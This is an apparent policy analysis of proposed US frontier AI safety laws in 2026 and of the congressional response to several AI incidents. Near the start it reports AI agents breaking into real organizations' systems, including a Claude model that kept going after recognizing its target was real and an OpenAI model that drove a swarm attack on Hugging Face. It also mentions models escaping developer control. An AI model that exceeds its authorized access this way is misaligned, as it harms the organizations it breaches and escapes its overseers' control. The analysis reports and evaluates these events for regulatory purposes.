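The Anthropic cases are harder because the models were doing roughly what Anthropic had asked. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that they were running hacking exercises on the mistaken assumption that everything around them was simulated. A company could argue that people made the mistake and that it never lost control.

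That argument is strongest for the internal model, which stopped on its own, and weakest for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real. Mythos 5 falls in between. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic might therefore have had to report only one of the three cases, even though the model that stopped and the one that continued had the same faulty setup. A regulator would want to hear about all three, because the same mistake could have worse results with a more capable model.

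The bill also requires a developer to report to the government but not to tell the organization whose systems its model entered. Anthropic told the three organizations voluntarily. In the Australian case, a report would have gone to the US government, where the bill requires officials to limit access to people who need the information. Those people might reasonably include a foreign government, but a duty to notify victims within a fixed number of days would be much safer.

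### Fifty casualties or $1 billion

Most of the FRONTIER Act's other provisions depend on a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The 2026 break-ins probably caused far less harm. OpenAI described stolen credentials and limited private data. According to the complaint, the Australian case involved reading data.

The standard is about risk, so actual damage does not determine whether the incident meets it. Hugging Face hosts software and data that many other companies use, and about 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack over two and a half days. A commerce secretary could argue that such agents might have caused a billion-dollar disruption if nobody had stopped them, while one who preferred not to act could point to the modest damage.

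What counts as damage may matter even more. The FRONTIER Act counts only "damage to, or loss of, property" toward its $1 billion threshold. Suppose an AI agent had caused the ground stop on 13 November and airlines had lost $2 billion in fares. Lost sales are not obviously lost property, so the developer could argue that the event fell below the threshold. Lieu's bill sets its threshold at $100 million in economic damage, which would include those losses much more easily. The FRONTIER Act could adopt that wording and keep its $1 billion threshold.

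### An attack with a model's help

All the main approaches anticipate biological weapons, but the reporting duties work poorly for them. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. If a frontier model had helped the sender, the FRONTIER Act would probably not have required a report, because its threshold is 50 casualties and the letters caused 22. Lieu's bill sets its threshold at ten deaths, so it might not have applied either. The commerce secretary could still have suspended the model on the ground that the next attack might be larger, but only if someone had told the secretary about the first.

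The act has an even larger gap for near misses. If a developer noticed a user asking for help with a pathogen and blocked the account, the act would not require a report, as with Dogwood's broken filter. The developer could stay silent while the user tried a rival's model. Requiring developers to report credible attempts to make mass-casualty weapons would be one of the most useful additions to the act.

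After a large attack, the developer might also dispute that its model was to blame. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, other than from another foundation model. Each step of the attack might appear in some published paper, even if the attacker could never have put the steps together alone. An investigator would then have to judge whether help like the model's was publicly available, which is harder than checking whether the facts were.

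Romney's lapsed bill fits this case best before a model's release, because it would have tested models for this danger and let an official block them. It had no clear way to withdraw a model once the official had allowed its release. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would also test for misuse, but by foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the US government, which may not include a lone attacker with a private grudge.

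### Stolen weights

The FRONTIER Act most clearly covers the theft of model weights, since every frontier developer would have to report it. But an order to the developer would not stop the thief from running the stolen copy. The FBI could investigate the theft under existing law.

Romney's bill would have had the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop or identify mandatory security standards for protecting weights, but it did not require developers to report a theft. Combining the two bills would take little drafting, because each already contains the requirement that the other lacks.

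### Models outside the threshold

On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform built around a large language model, to automate cyberattacks. The attackers had targeted banks, hospitals, governments and other organizations since at least August, according to the Los Angeles Times. The frontier bills mainly regulate whoever trains or substantially changes a very large model. The makers of ARTEX might have no obligations under them even if the platform ran on such a model, because connecting a model to hacking tools is not training it.

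OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the July attack. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations reaches that level, neither the AI Risk Evaluation Act nor the FRONTIER Act would require anything of its developer. The AI Agent Accountability Act looks better suited because its test is whether the developer had reason to know that its agent could hack, not how much computation was used. Existing hacking law covers criminals who run such agents deliberately.

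The AI Risk Evaluation Act covers systems meant for US or foreign commerce, and the FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in either, so a Chinese company serving a large model to American customers could fall under both. But collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be nearly impossible. A foreign developer that only publishes its weights for free could also dispute that it is engaged in US commerce.

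The bills may have more practical effect on Americans who adapt a large foreign model. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold counts as its developer. A startup that downloads such a model and retrains it for legal work could owe at least $1 million a day if it did not take part in federal testing. The FRONTIER Act may also apply to such a startup, because it measures a model by adding the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a startup must count computation that another company paid for. An exemption for small modifications would remove most of the burden.

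### Outages that nobody attacked

No bill would have reached the November outages if the official explanations are right. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to many organizations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI might still have contributed, because it finds flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch many systems at once, which strains them. In that case, no model misbehaved and no developer did anything a safety law would prohibit.

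A law suited to this problem would help infrastructure operators test patches and coordinate when to install them, and would hardly involve frontier developers. Even if investigators later found that an AI agent had caused some of the outages, the bills would still depend on a developer recognizing its own agent and reporting it. The FRONTIER Act is a poor tool for finding out whether AI was responsible, which was the main question in November, because it gives the under secretary no power to demand records from an airline or bank.

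### What existing state law already reaches

Bonta's lawsuit relies on laws that do not mention AI. The state claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and violated California's ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

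If the suit succeeds, general state law will cover internal testing that the AI Risk Evaluation Act, and probably Lieu's bill, would not. State enforcement is slow, since California filed four months after the attack. The penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation per defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The greater threats to OpenAI are an order to change its practices and the loss of any profits from misconduct.

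The FRONTIER Act would probably allow this suit, because its override of state law exempts general laws that do not target AI developers. But if the court ordered outside audits of OpenAI's tests, the company could argue that the order was a new state requirement of the kind the act forbids. Congress should state that courts can still order such remedies under general laws.

### Slower harms

The frontier bills are poorly suited to harm that builds up over thousands of conversations. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, alleging that its chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages violence or suicide. Florida's suit accuses the company of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation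 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The FRONTIER Act counts casualties within a single incident, so 500 injuries from separate incidents would not qualify as a catastrophe.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would not cover this case, however many people were hurt, because planning a shooting is not among the kinds of conduct it lists. The AI LEAD Act would be much more useful to the victims' families, because it covers ordinary chatbots and lets injured people sue.

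The FRONTIER Act covers fraud in the form of theft by false pretense, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could cause more than $1 billion in losses in one incident. It would not reach a criminal who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, because the criminal is supervising it, or a thousand small scams, because each is a separate incident. Job losses are even further outside the act. The AI Risk Evaluation Act does mention harm to labor markets, but a laboratory test of a model can reveal little about how many employers will use it to replace staff.

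Families can tell members of Congress what happened to their children, which is part of why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. Audits and reporting thresholds are harder to argue for with personal stories. The next incident that leads Congress to act could therefore be another harm to minors, and the resulting bill could do nothing about break-ins or weapons.

### Whether a poor fit is better than nothing

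Supporters of passing whatever bill is ready can argue that an imperfect law gives the government an office, staff and legal powers to build on. The history of drug regulation supports this argument. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration later used that power to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market, although Congress did not have thalidomide in mind when it passed the 1938 law.

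The same history supports the opposite view. Congress did not require companies to show that their drugs worked until 1962, after another disaster in which thalidomide harmed thousands of babies abroad. The gap had lasted 24 years. Passing an AI law could similarly delay a better one, because members who had already voted for a law would face less pressure to improve it, and companies could ask for time to adjust to the existing rules.

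The effect of a poorly fitting law depends partly on which state powers it removes. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would do little about most of the seven cases, but it would leave state laws largely alone, require a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and expire after seven years. The plan and the expiry would give Congress reasons to return to the subject even without another incident. The FRONTIER Act would reach more of the cases, but its override of state reporting and audit laws has no end date. If it did not cover the next kind of incident, states could not add their own reporting rule.

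A law that fits the incident badly is still worth passing if it collects reports on a wide range of failures and leaves Congress and the states free to add to it. If it covers only the last incident and permanently stops the states from addressing the next one, it would be wiser to wait a few months for better text. That choice is harder right after an attack, when members may not yet know whose model was involved or what kind of failure occurred.

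## Who backs which bill in Congress and among AI companies

Waiting for better bill text makes sense only if members of Congress would vote for it, and there is little evidence on whether they would. The frontier bills have few cosponsors, and AI companies ask for federal rules far more often than they endorse a particular bill.

### Cosponsors so far

The table counts lead sponsors and cosponsors together. The last column shows how many of them sit on a committee that would have to act first.

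| Bill | Sponsors | Date of count | On the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | 9 September 2026 | 4 on Energy and Commerce, 3 on Science |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | June 2026 | 1 on Commerce |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats | February 2026 | 4 on Commerce |
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | September 2025 | 2 on Judiciary |

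Obernolte sits on both House committees, so the FRONTIER Act's row counts him twice. LegiScan still listed only the bill's original six backers on 9 September. By 18 November, Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors from both parties, or 12 backers with Obernolte. Support doubled in those ten weeks, though the House was away campaigning for part of that time, but 12 members are still less than 3% of the House.

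The first sponsor from the other party can be harder to win than later ones. LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that she was moved to support the bill by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. That was weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so alarming news about a model's abilities may win a sponsor even without an attack.

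Having sponsors on the relevant committee does not guarantee a bill a vote. All four sponsors of S. 3952 sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is its senior Democrat, yet there is no record of a vote on the bill. Neither chair of the two House committees was an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will choose new chairs in January, which should make Trahan and the bill's other Democratic sponsors better able to advance it.

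### What a cosponsor count predicts

Two bills from other fields show how little the number of cosponsors can matter. Only four senators, two from each party, wrote the Senate version of the 2026 permitting law. The Senate passed it without sending it through committee (Lundquist, *Opposition to permitting bill mounts as House takes up jobs act*). Fourteen Democrats and an independent voted for it there, as did 46 Democrats in the House (KUNC, *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk*, 2026). The Dignity Act, an immigration bill, had more than 50 cosponsors in November 2026, including 20 Republicans, and was still gaining cosponsors more than a year after its introduction (Blaze Media, *Rep. Salazar's amnesty bill has growing support*, 2026).

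Senate leaders gave the permitting bill floor time, and Trump had signaled that he would sign it. Many Republicans call the immigration bill an amnesty, and its cosponsors cannot schedule a vote. A long list of cosponsors is better evidence of who would defend a bill in a markup than of how either chamber would vote. Cosponsors in one chamber are also not evidence of support in the other, and all 12 of the FRONTIER Act's supporters are in the House.

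The FRONTIER Act's Republican cosponsors signed on to the July version, which includes an emergency power and limits on state law. They have not committed to Trahan's November revisions. If she reintroduces the bill in January with stronger terms, she will have to ask each of them again.

She may also face competition from members who want a stricter law. Crowell & Moring describes a plan by Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat just elected to the Senate from Michigan, that would ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. Ro Khanna's planned bill would prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, and would impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is joining the House and wants independently verified safety standards and fines. All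 three could vote for the FRONTIER Act as a first step, or hold out for a stricter bill if they thought an incident had made it possible to pass one.

Support from outside groups can make it safer for a member of Congress to cosponsor a bill. Safety advocates attacked the June draft of the Great American AI Act, but several changed their view after the sponsors rewrote it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had judged the draft harmful on balance, called the July bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced. Daniel King, who reports this, works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and wants the House to pass the bill. He would amend it so that a model could also qualify as a frontier model through its scores on rigorous benchmarks, regardless of its training computation. Support from both safety advocates and a conservative think tank would probably reassure a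 nervous Republican more than a twelfth cosponsor would.

### Company positions on named bills

AI companies have asked Congress for rules since 2023, but the rules they want have changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He did not commit OpenAI to a bill on either occasion.

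Companies came closest to jointly endorsing federal legislation in October 2024, when more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter urging Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year. The Future of AI Innovation Act and its House counterpart would have done that, but both lapsed. The companies had little to lose by supporting these bills, since neither would have required developers to do anything.

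State bills have forced companies to take more specific positions. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, though xAI later sued over Colorado's AI Act. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A year later it endorsed California's SB 53, which now requires published safety plans. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. In September 2026 it broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

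The positions of Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on the federal bills are harder to determine, because none of them appears to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act or the AI Risk Evaluation Act by name. At a hearing in September 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed a framework from Hawley and Blumenthal that then included licensing. That framework was an outline, and his praise does not show whether Microsoft supports the testing bill the two senators introduced two years later. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so its main disputes in Congress have been over exports. It opposed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

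Trade groups let companies benefit from a campaign without taking a public position on a bill. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, campaigns for overriding state AI laws.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) goes through it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

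Under the blueprint, companies would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, including progress toward AI systems that improve themselves;
- publish safety plans and a report on their evaluations;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report critical safety incidents;
- protect unreleased model weights and employees who raise concerns.

OpenAI also opposes giving companies a blanket exemption from liability for severe harm.

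The blueprint's most important proposal is a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluations would begin once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the company would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

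Khan points out that the rule would bind least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests giving the center a limited extension instead. As it stands, CAISI would either never be ready for the duty to start or miss many of its deadlines. OpenAI responds that Congress should fund the center properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. But that would take years, and if Congress overrode state rules at the same time, the gap before federal rules began would be even longer than under the FRONTIER Act.

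Khan also finds that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depend on that term. The reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models". That wording became important a few weeks later because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that it had to report only the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

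On 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national rules. That call does not necessarily go further than the June blueprint, which already included mandatory testing that could not have stopped a release. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would need to know whether OpenAI accepts the commerce secretary's emergency orders.

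### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic published its own framework on 10 June. It covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted mandatory independent testing and a law letting the government block or delay dangerous releases. Khan compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft testing and contrasts it with OpenAI's evaluator, which could not block anything.

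On 16 October, Politico published the leaked text of a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports the main terms. Anthropic says the bill turns its June framework into legislative language.

Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and maintain a security program. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

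Outside evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

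To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, who could suspend the model's release, development or use inside the company. The commerce secretary could not order a halt, and no other federal department, agency or officer could ask the judge for one.

The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

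The trigger is narrow. A foreseeable $900 million risk would not meet it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*. As reported, the list of causes also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. A model that gave a terrorist the recipe for a nerve agent while remaining fully under its developer's control might not qualify, however many people were at risk.

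The 72-hour deadline is also weaker than it looks because it starts only when the assessment ends. An evaluator that found a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment might have no duty to report it for seven more weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the 72 hours start when the assessor decides that there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

Hashim's main objection to the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill is that they could certify themselves, with no license and no federal standards. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. This gap is odd in a bill from Anthropic. King recalls that one of its founders, Jack Clark, worked with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in 2023 to propose "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government would license private regulators. The FRONTIER Act follows that idea more closely than Anthropic's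 draft does.

The court procedure would make a halt slower and less certain. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act the same day and defend the order afterwards.

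Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. The administration barred it from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report that officials and executives settled the June suspension in hurried phone calls. But Anthropic's draft bill might not prevent another such suspension. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place.

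### Reactions and revisions

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Wiener thought it did too little for public safety. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected that its lower threshold for frontier models would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to a Russian technology site's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

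Some parts of Anthropic's draft bill are better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises the draft's security rules and its ways of handling containment failures and the automation of AI research. Its whistleblower protections would fill a gap in the July bill. The blog thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything in the draft. That is probably true of the power to halt a model. But Cimino says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which would cover the attack more clearly than the FRONTIER Act's undefined "loss of control".

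The override of state laws was the hardest part for Anthropic to defend. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the October draft contradicts that statement. The June statement allows an override if the federal law is strong, so the dispute is over whether the draft is strong enough. The draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules once state laws were overridden. The June framework would have been much better for the states.

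Cimino conceded two days after the leak that the wording on state law was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He wants to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company is able to shut down a model. The company is also reconsidering the thresholds, the reporting duty and how to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

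| | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | CAISI certifies them | They register and certify themselves | Commerce Department licenses them |
| Who can halt a model | Nobody new | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary |
| State laws it would override | Those on the same frontier risks | Disclosure, evaluation, incident reports, halts | Disclosure, audits, incident reports |
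| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

### Whether company support helps a bill

A company's support could remove an obstacle, because one company may be able to delay a bill even when the Senate majority leader and the chair of the Commerce Committee back it. In July, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a Senate bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Cimino also says some members will not pass an AI bill unless it limits state or federal regulation, so a company that offers an override may win votes that a safety group could not.

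The same episode supports the opposite reading, that companies trade their support for weaker terms. Anthropic wanted the Senate bill to require public disclosures and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders. Its own draft requires the disclosures and makes halts hard to obtain. Public disclosure costs Anthropic little, because it already publishes safety plans and test results, while a halt could cost it billions of dollars. OpenAI's blueprint similarly requires testing but includes no power to stop a release.

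A company's agreement also does not bind the president. Zweifel-Keegan recalls the White House's objection to new AI rulemaking bodies. Anthropic's draft conflicts less with that objection than the FRONTIER Act does, because the draft gives the Commerce Department little to decide. That might make it easier for Trump to sign, but he has clashed with Anthropic all year, and his former AI adviser dislikes the draft's threshold.

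Each reading is right in some cases, depending on who wrote the text. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener had already written the bill, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. The endorsement countered the objection that the industry could not accept the bill, and Anthropic did not choose every term. When a company writes the text, it settles the most consequential questions before anyone else sees the draft. Anthropic began revising its own draft only after Politico had published it.

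An incident would make this problem worse. Hurried staff would look for complete bill text, and Anthropic has already given some offices a draft. The company whose model caused the incident would have the strongest reason to support a quick, mild law. Trahan and Obernolte could guard against this by publicly asking each large developer now whether it would accept the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors and emergency orders as written. Even a refusal would show them which provisions they will have to defend.

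## How Congress responded to the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026. By 4 December, 20 weeks later, Congress had passed no law that puts safety duties on frontier developers, even though members already had several finished bills. In the same months, Congress overhauled energy permitting and came close to limiting sales of AI chips to China. Those two efforts show what this Congress could do when its leaders wanted a law.

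### From the break-in to the recess

Members introduced three frontier bills within a week of the disclosure. Warner's testing bill came on 21 July, and the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. There is no record of a committee vote on any of them. Cruz had scheduled a Commerce Committee markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan. The Senate bill he was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar was on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic.

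Pressure returned in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. They did not, and most routes to a quick law closed that week. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that would last past the election. On 14 September, Trump dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax.

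Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI Risk Evaluation Act, which had been in the Commerce Committee for almost a year. In a letter that Solender obtained, they argued that hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. No vote followed, and by the end of the month Hawley was promoting liability instead, with a hearing on 30 September and the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day.

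On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act without going through committee. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he was unsure whether anyone would object. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame-duck session too. Rand Paul's objection ended the attempt. Stanciuc had reported only a day earlier that Kennedy was about to introduce the bill, so other senators probably had little time to read it. The DEFIANCE Act, by contrast, was already familiar to senators when they passed it in January.

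### The draft that nobody published

The text with the most powerful backers was the one that outsiders could not read. Thune controlled the Senate floor, Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill, and Klobuchar could bring Democrats. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and others close to the talks, describes these terms:

- Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
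- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The rules would cover the most capable models. Reuters listed three US companies that have such models: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

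A duty of care can be short because Congress sets the goal and leaves the method to the company. That brevity makes it attractive when Congress is in a hurry. But the company cannot be sure beforehand that it has done enough, and a court would have to judge its precautions after something had gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act is much longer because it specifies what companies must write down, whom they must hire and when they must report.

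The Senate draft was also poorly suited to the summer's events. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack, so a power to block releases would not have applied to it, and a duty covering product design might not have either. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Senators could have responded to a break-in by AI agents with a law that would not have covered the next one.

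There is no record that the three senators introduced their draft. In November Cruz was already speaking of the next Congress.

### The election, the outages and a leadership contest

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, so they had less reason to accept Republican terms in the lame-duck session. If they waited until January, they could negotiate while holding a majority and the committee chairs. Republicans had two months left to pass a frontier law on their own terms, including an override of state laws, but their leaders did not bring one to the floor.

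The outages began ten days after the election. They disrupted far more people than the July attack, but officials found no evidence of a cyberattack, so nobody could name a developer that a new law should have restrained. Maryland's Chris Van Hollen led calls in Congress for the Federal Aviation Administration to be more open, and urged it to pause a new AI tool for managing air traffic until it had done more testing.

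House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus the same month, with Moran, the Republican co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act, among its co-chairs. Lau and colleagues report that when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress. This could help, since nobody connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack for several days. However, a caucus is an informal group that cannot demand a company's records or send a bill to the floor.

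AI also figured in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and a select committee on AI. Van Hollen published his answer on 23 November, citing recent cyber disruptions. According to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, he proposed:

- mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies;
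- liability for developers;
- a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control;
- a bipartisan joint committee to write legislation.

Schumer's office replied that he had spent months preparing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming committee chairs, but gave no list of provisions.

Schumer won on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, defeating Van Hollen, who had the more detailed AI plan (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). The result is weak evidence of how Democrats would vote on that plan, because the contest was mostly about Schumer's ten years as leader and the party's strategy against Trump.

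### Chip controls in the defense bill

While the frontier bills waited, three bills on AI chips moved toward passage in the annual defense bill. Adding a measure from another committee's jurisdiction requires the approval of that committee's leaders and the party leaders, and a frontier bill would have to go through the same process. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

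The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues described a November version that would have banned the most advanced chips permanently, so the negotiators may have shortened the ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, though companies could still service some restricted machines with US permission.

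Two attempts to pass AI measures through the defense bill had failed in 2025. Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the final text, and Republican leaders failed to attach a limit on state AI laws.

In November 2026 a scandal weakened Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was out of office for 11 days, and allegations that the company's chips had reached China drew much more attention. Huang admitted under oath on 1 December that some had, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The article also suggests that Republican leaders wanted to set their own terms before Democrats took over. Johnson, Jeffries, Thune and Schumer had all by then spoken in favor of acting.

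As of 4 December, the chip limits were not law. Leaders had not released the final defense bill, though Eastland's sources expected it within days. Party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the chip limits had a good chance of becoming law.

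The permitting law was the closest Congress came to enacting an AI law in these months. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that it requires new data centers either to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. The law does not address the safety of the models that run in them.

### Why there was no frontier law by December

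| | Energy permitting | Chip controls | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Complete in September | Complete, with small late changes | Complete bills without leaders' support; an unfinished draft with it |
| Party leaders | Senate leaders gave it floor time | Leaders of both parties in favor | Thune negotiating; Johnson opposed to acting before the election |
| President | In favor | White House fought a similar bill in 2025; Trump has opposed selling China the best chips | Says little regulation is needed |
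| Vehicle | Its own floor votes | Defense bill | None |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Law | Cleared for the final text, awaiting votes | No floor vote |

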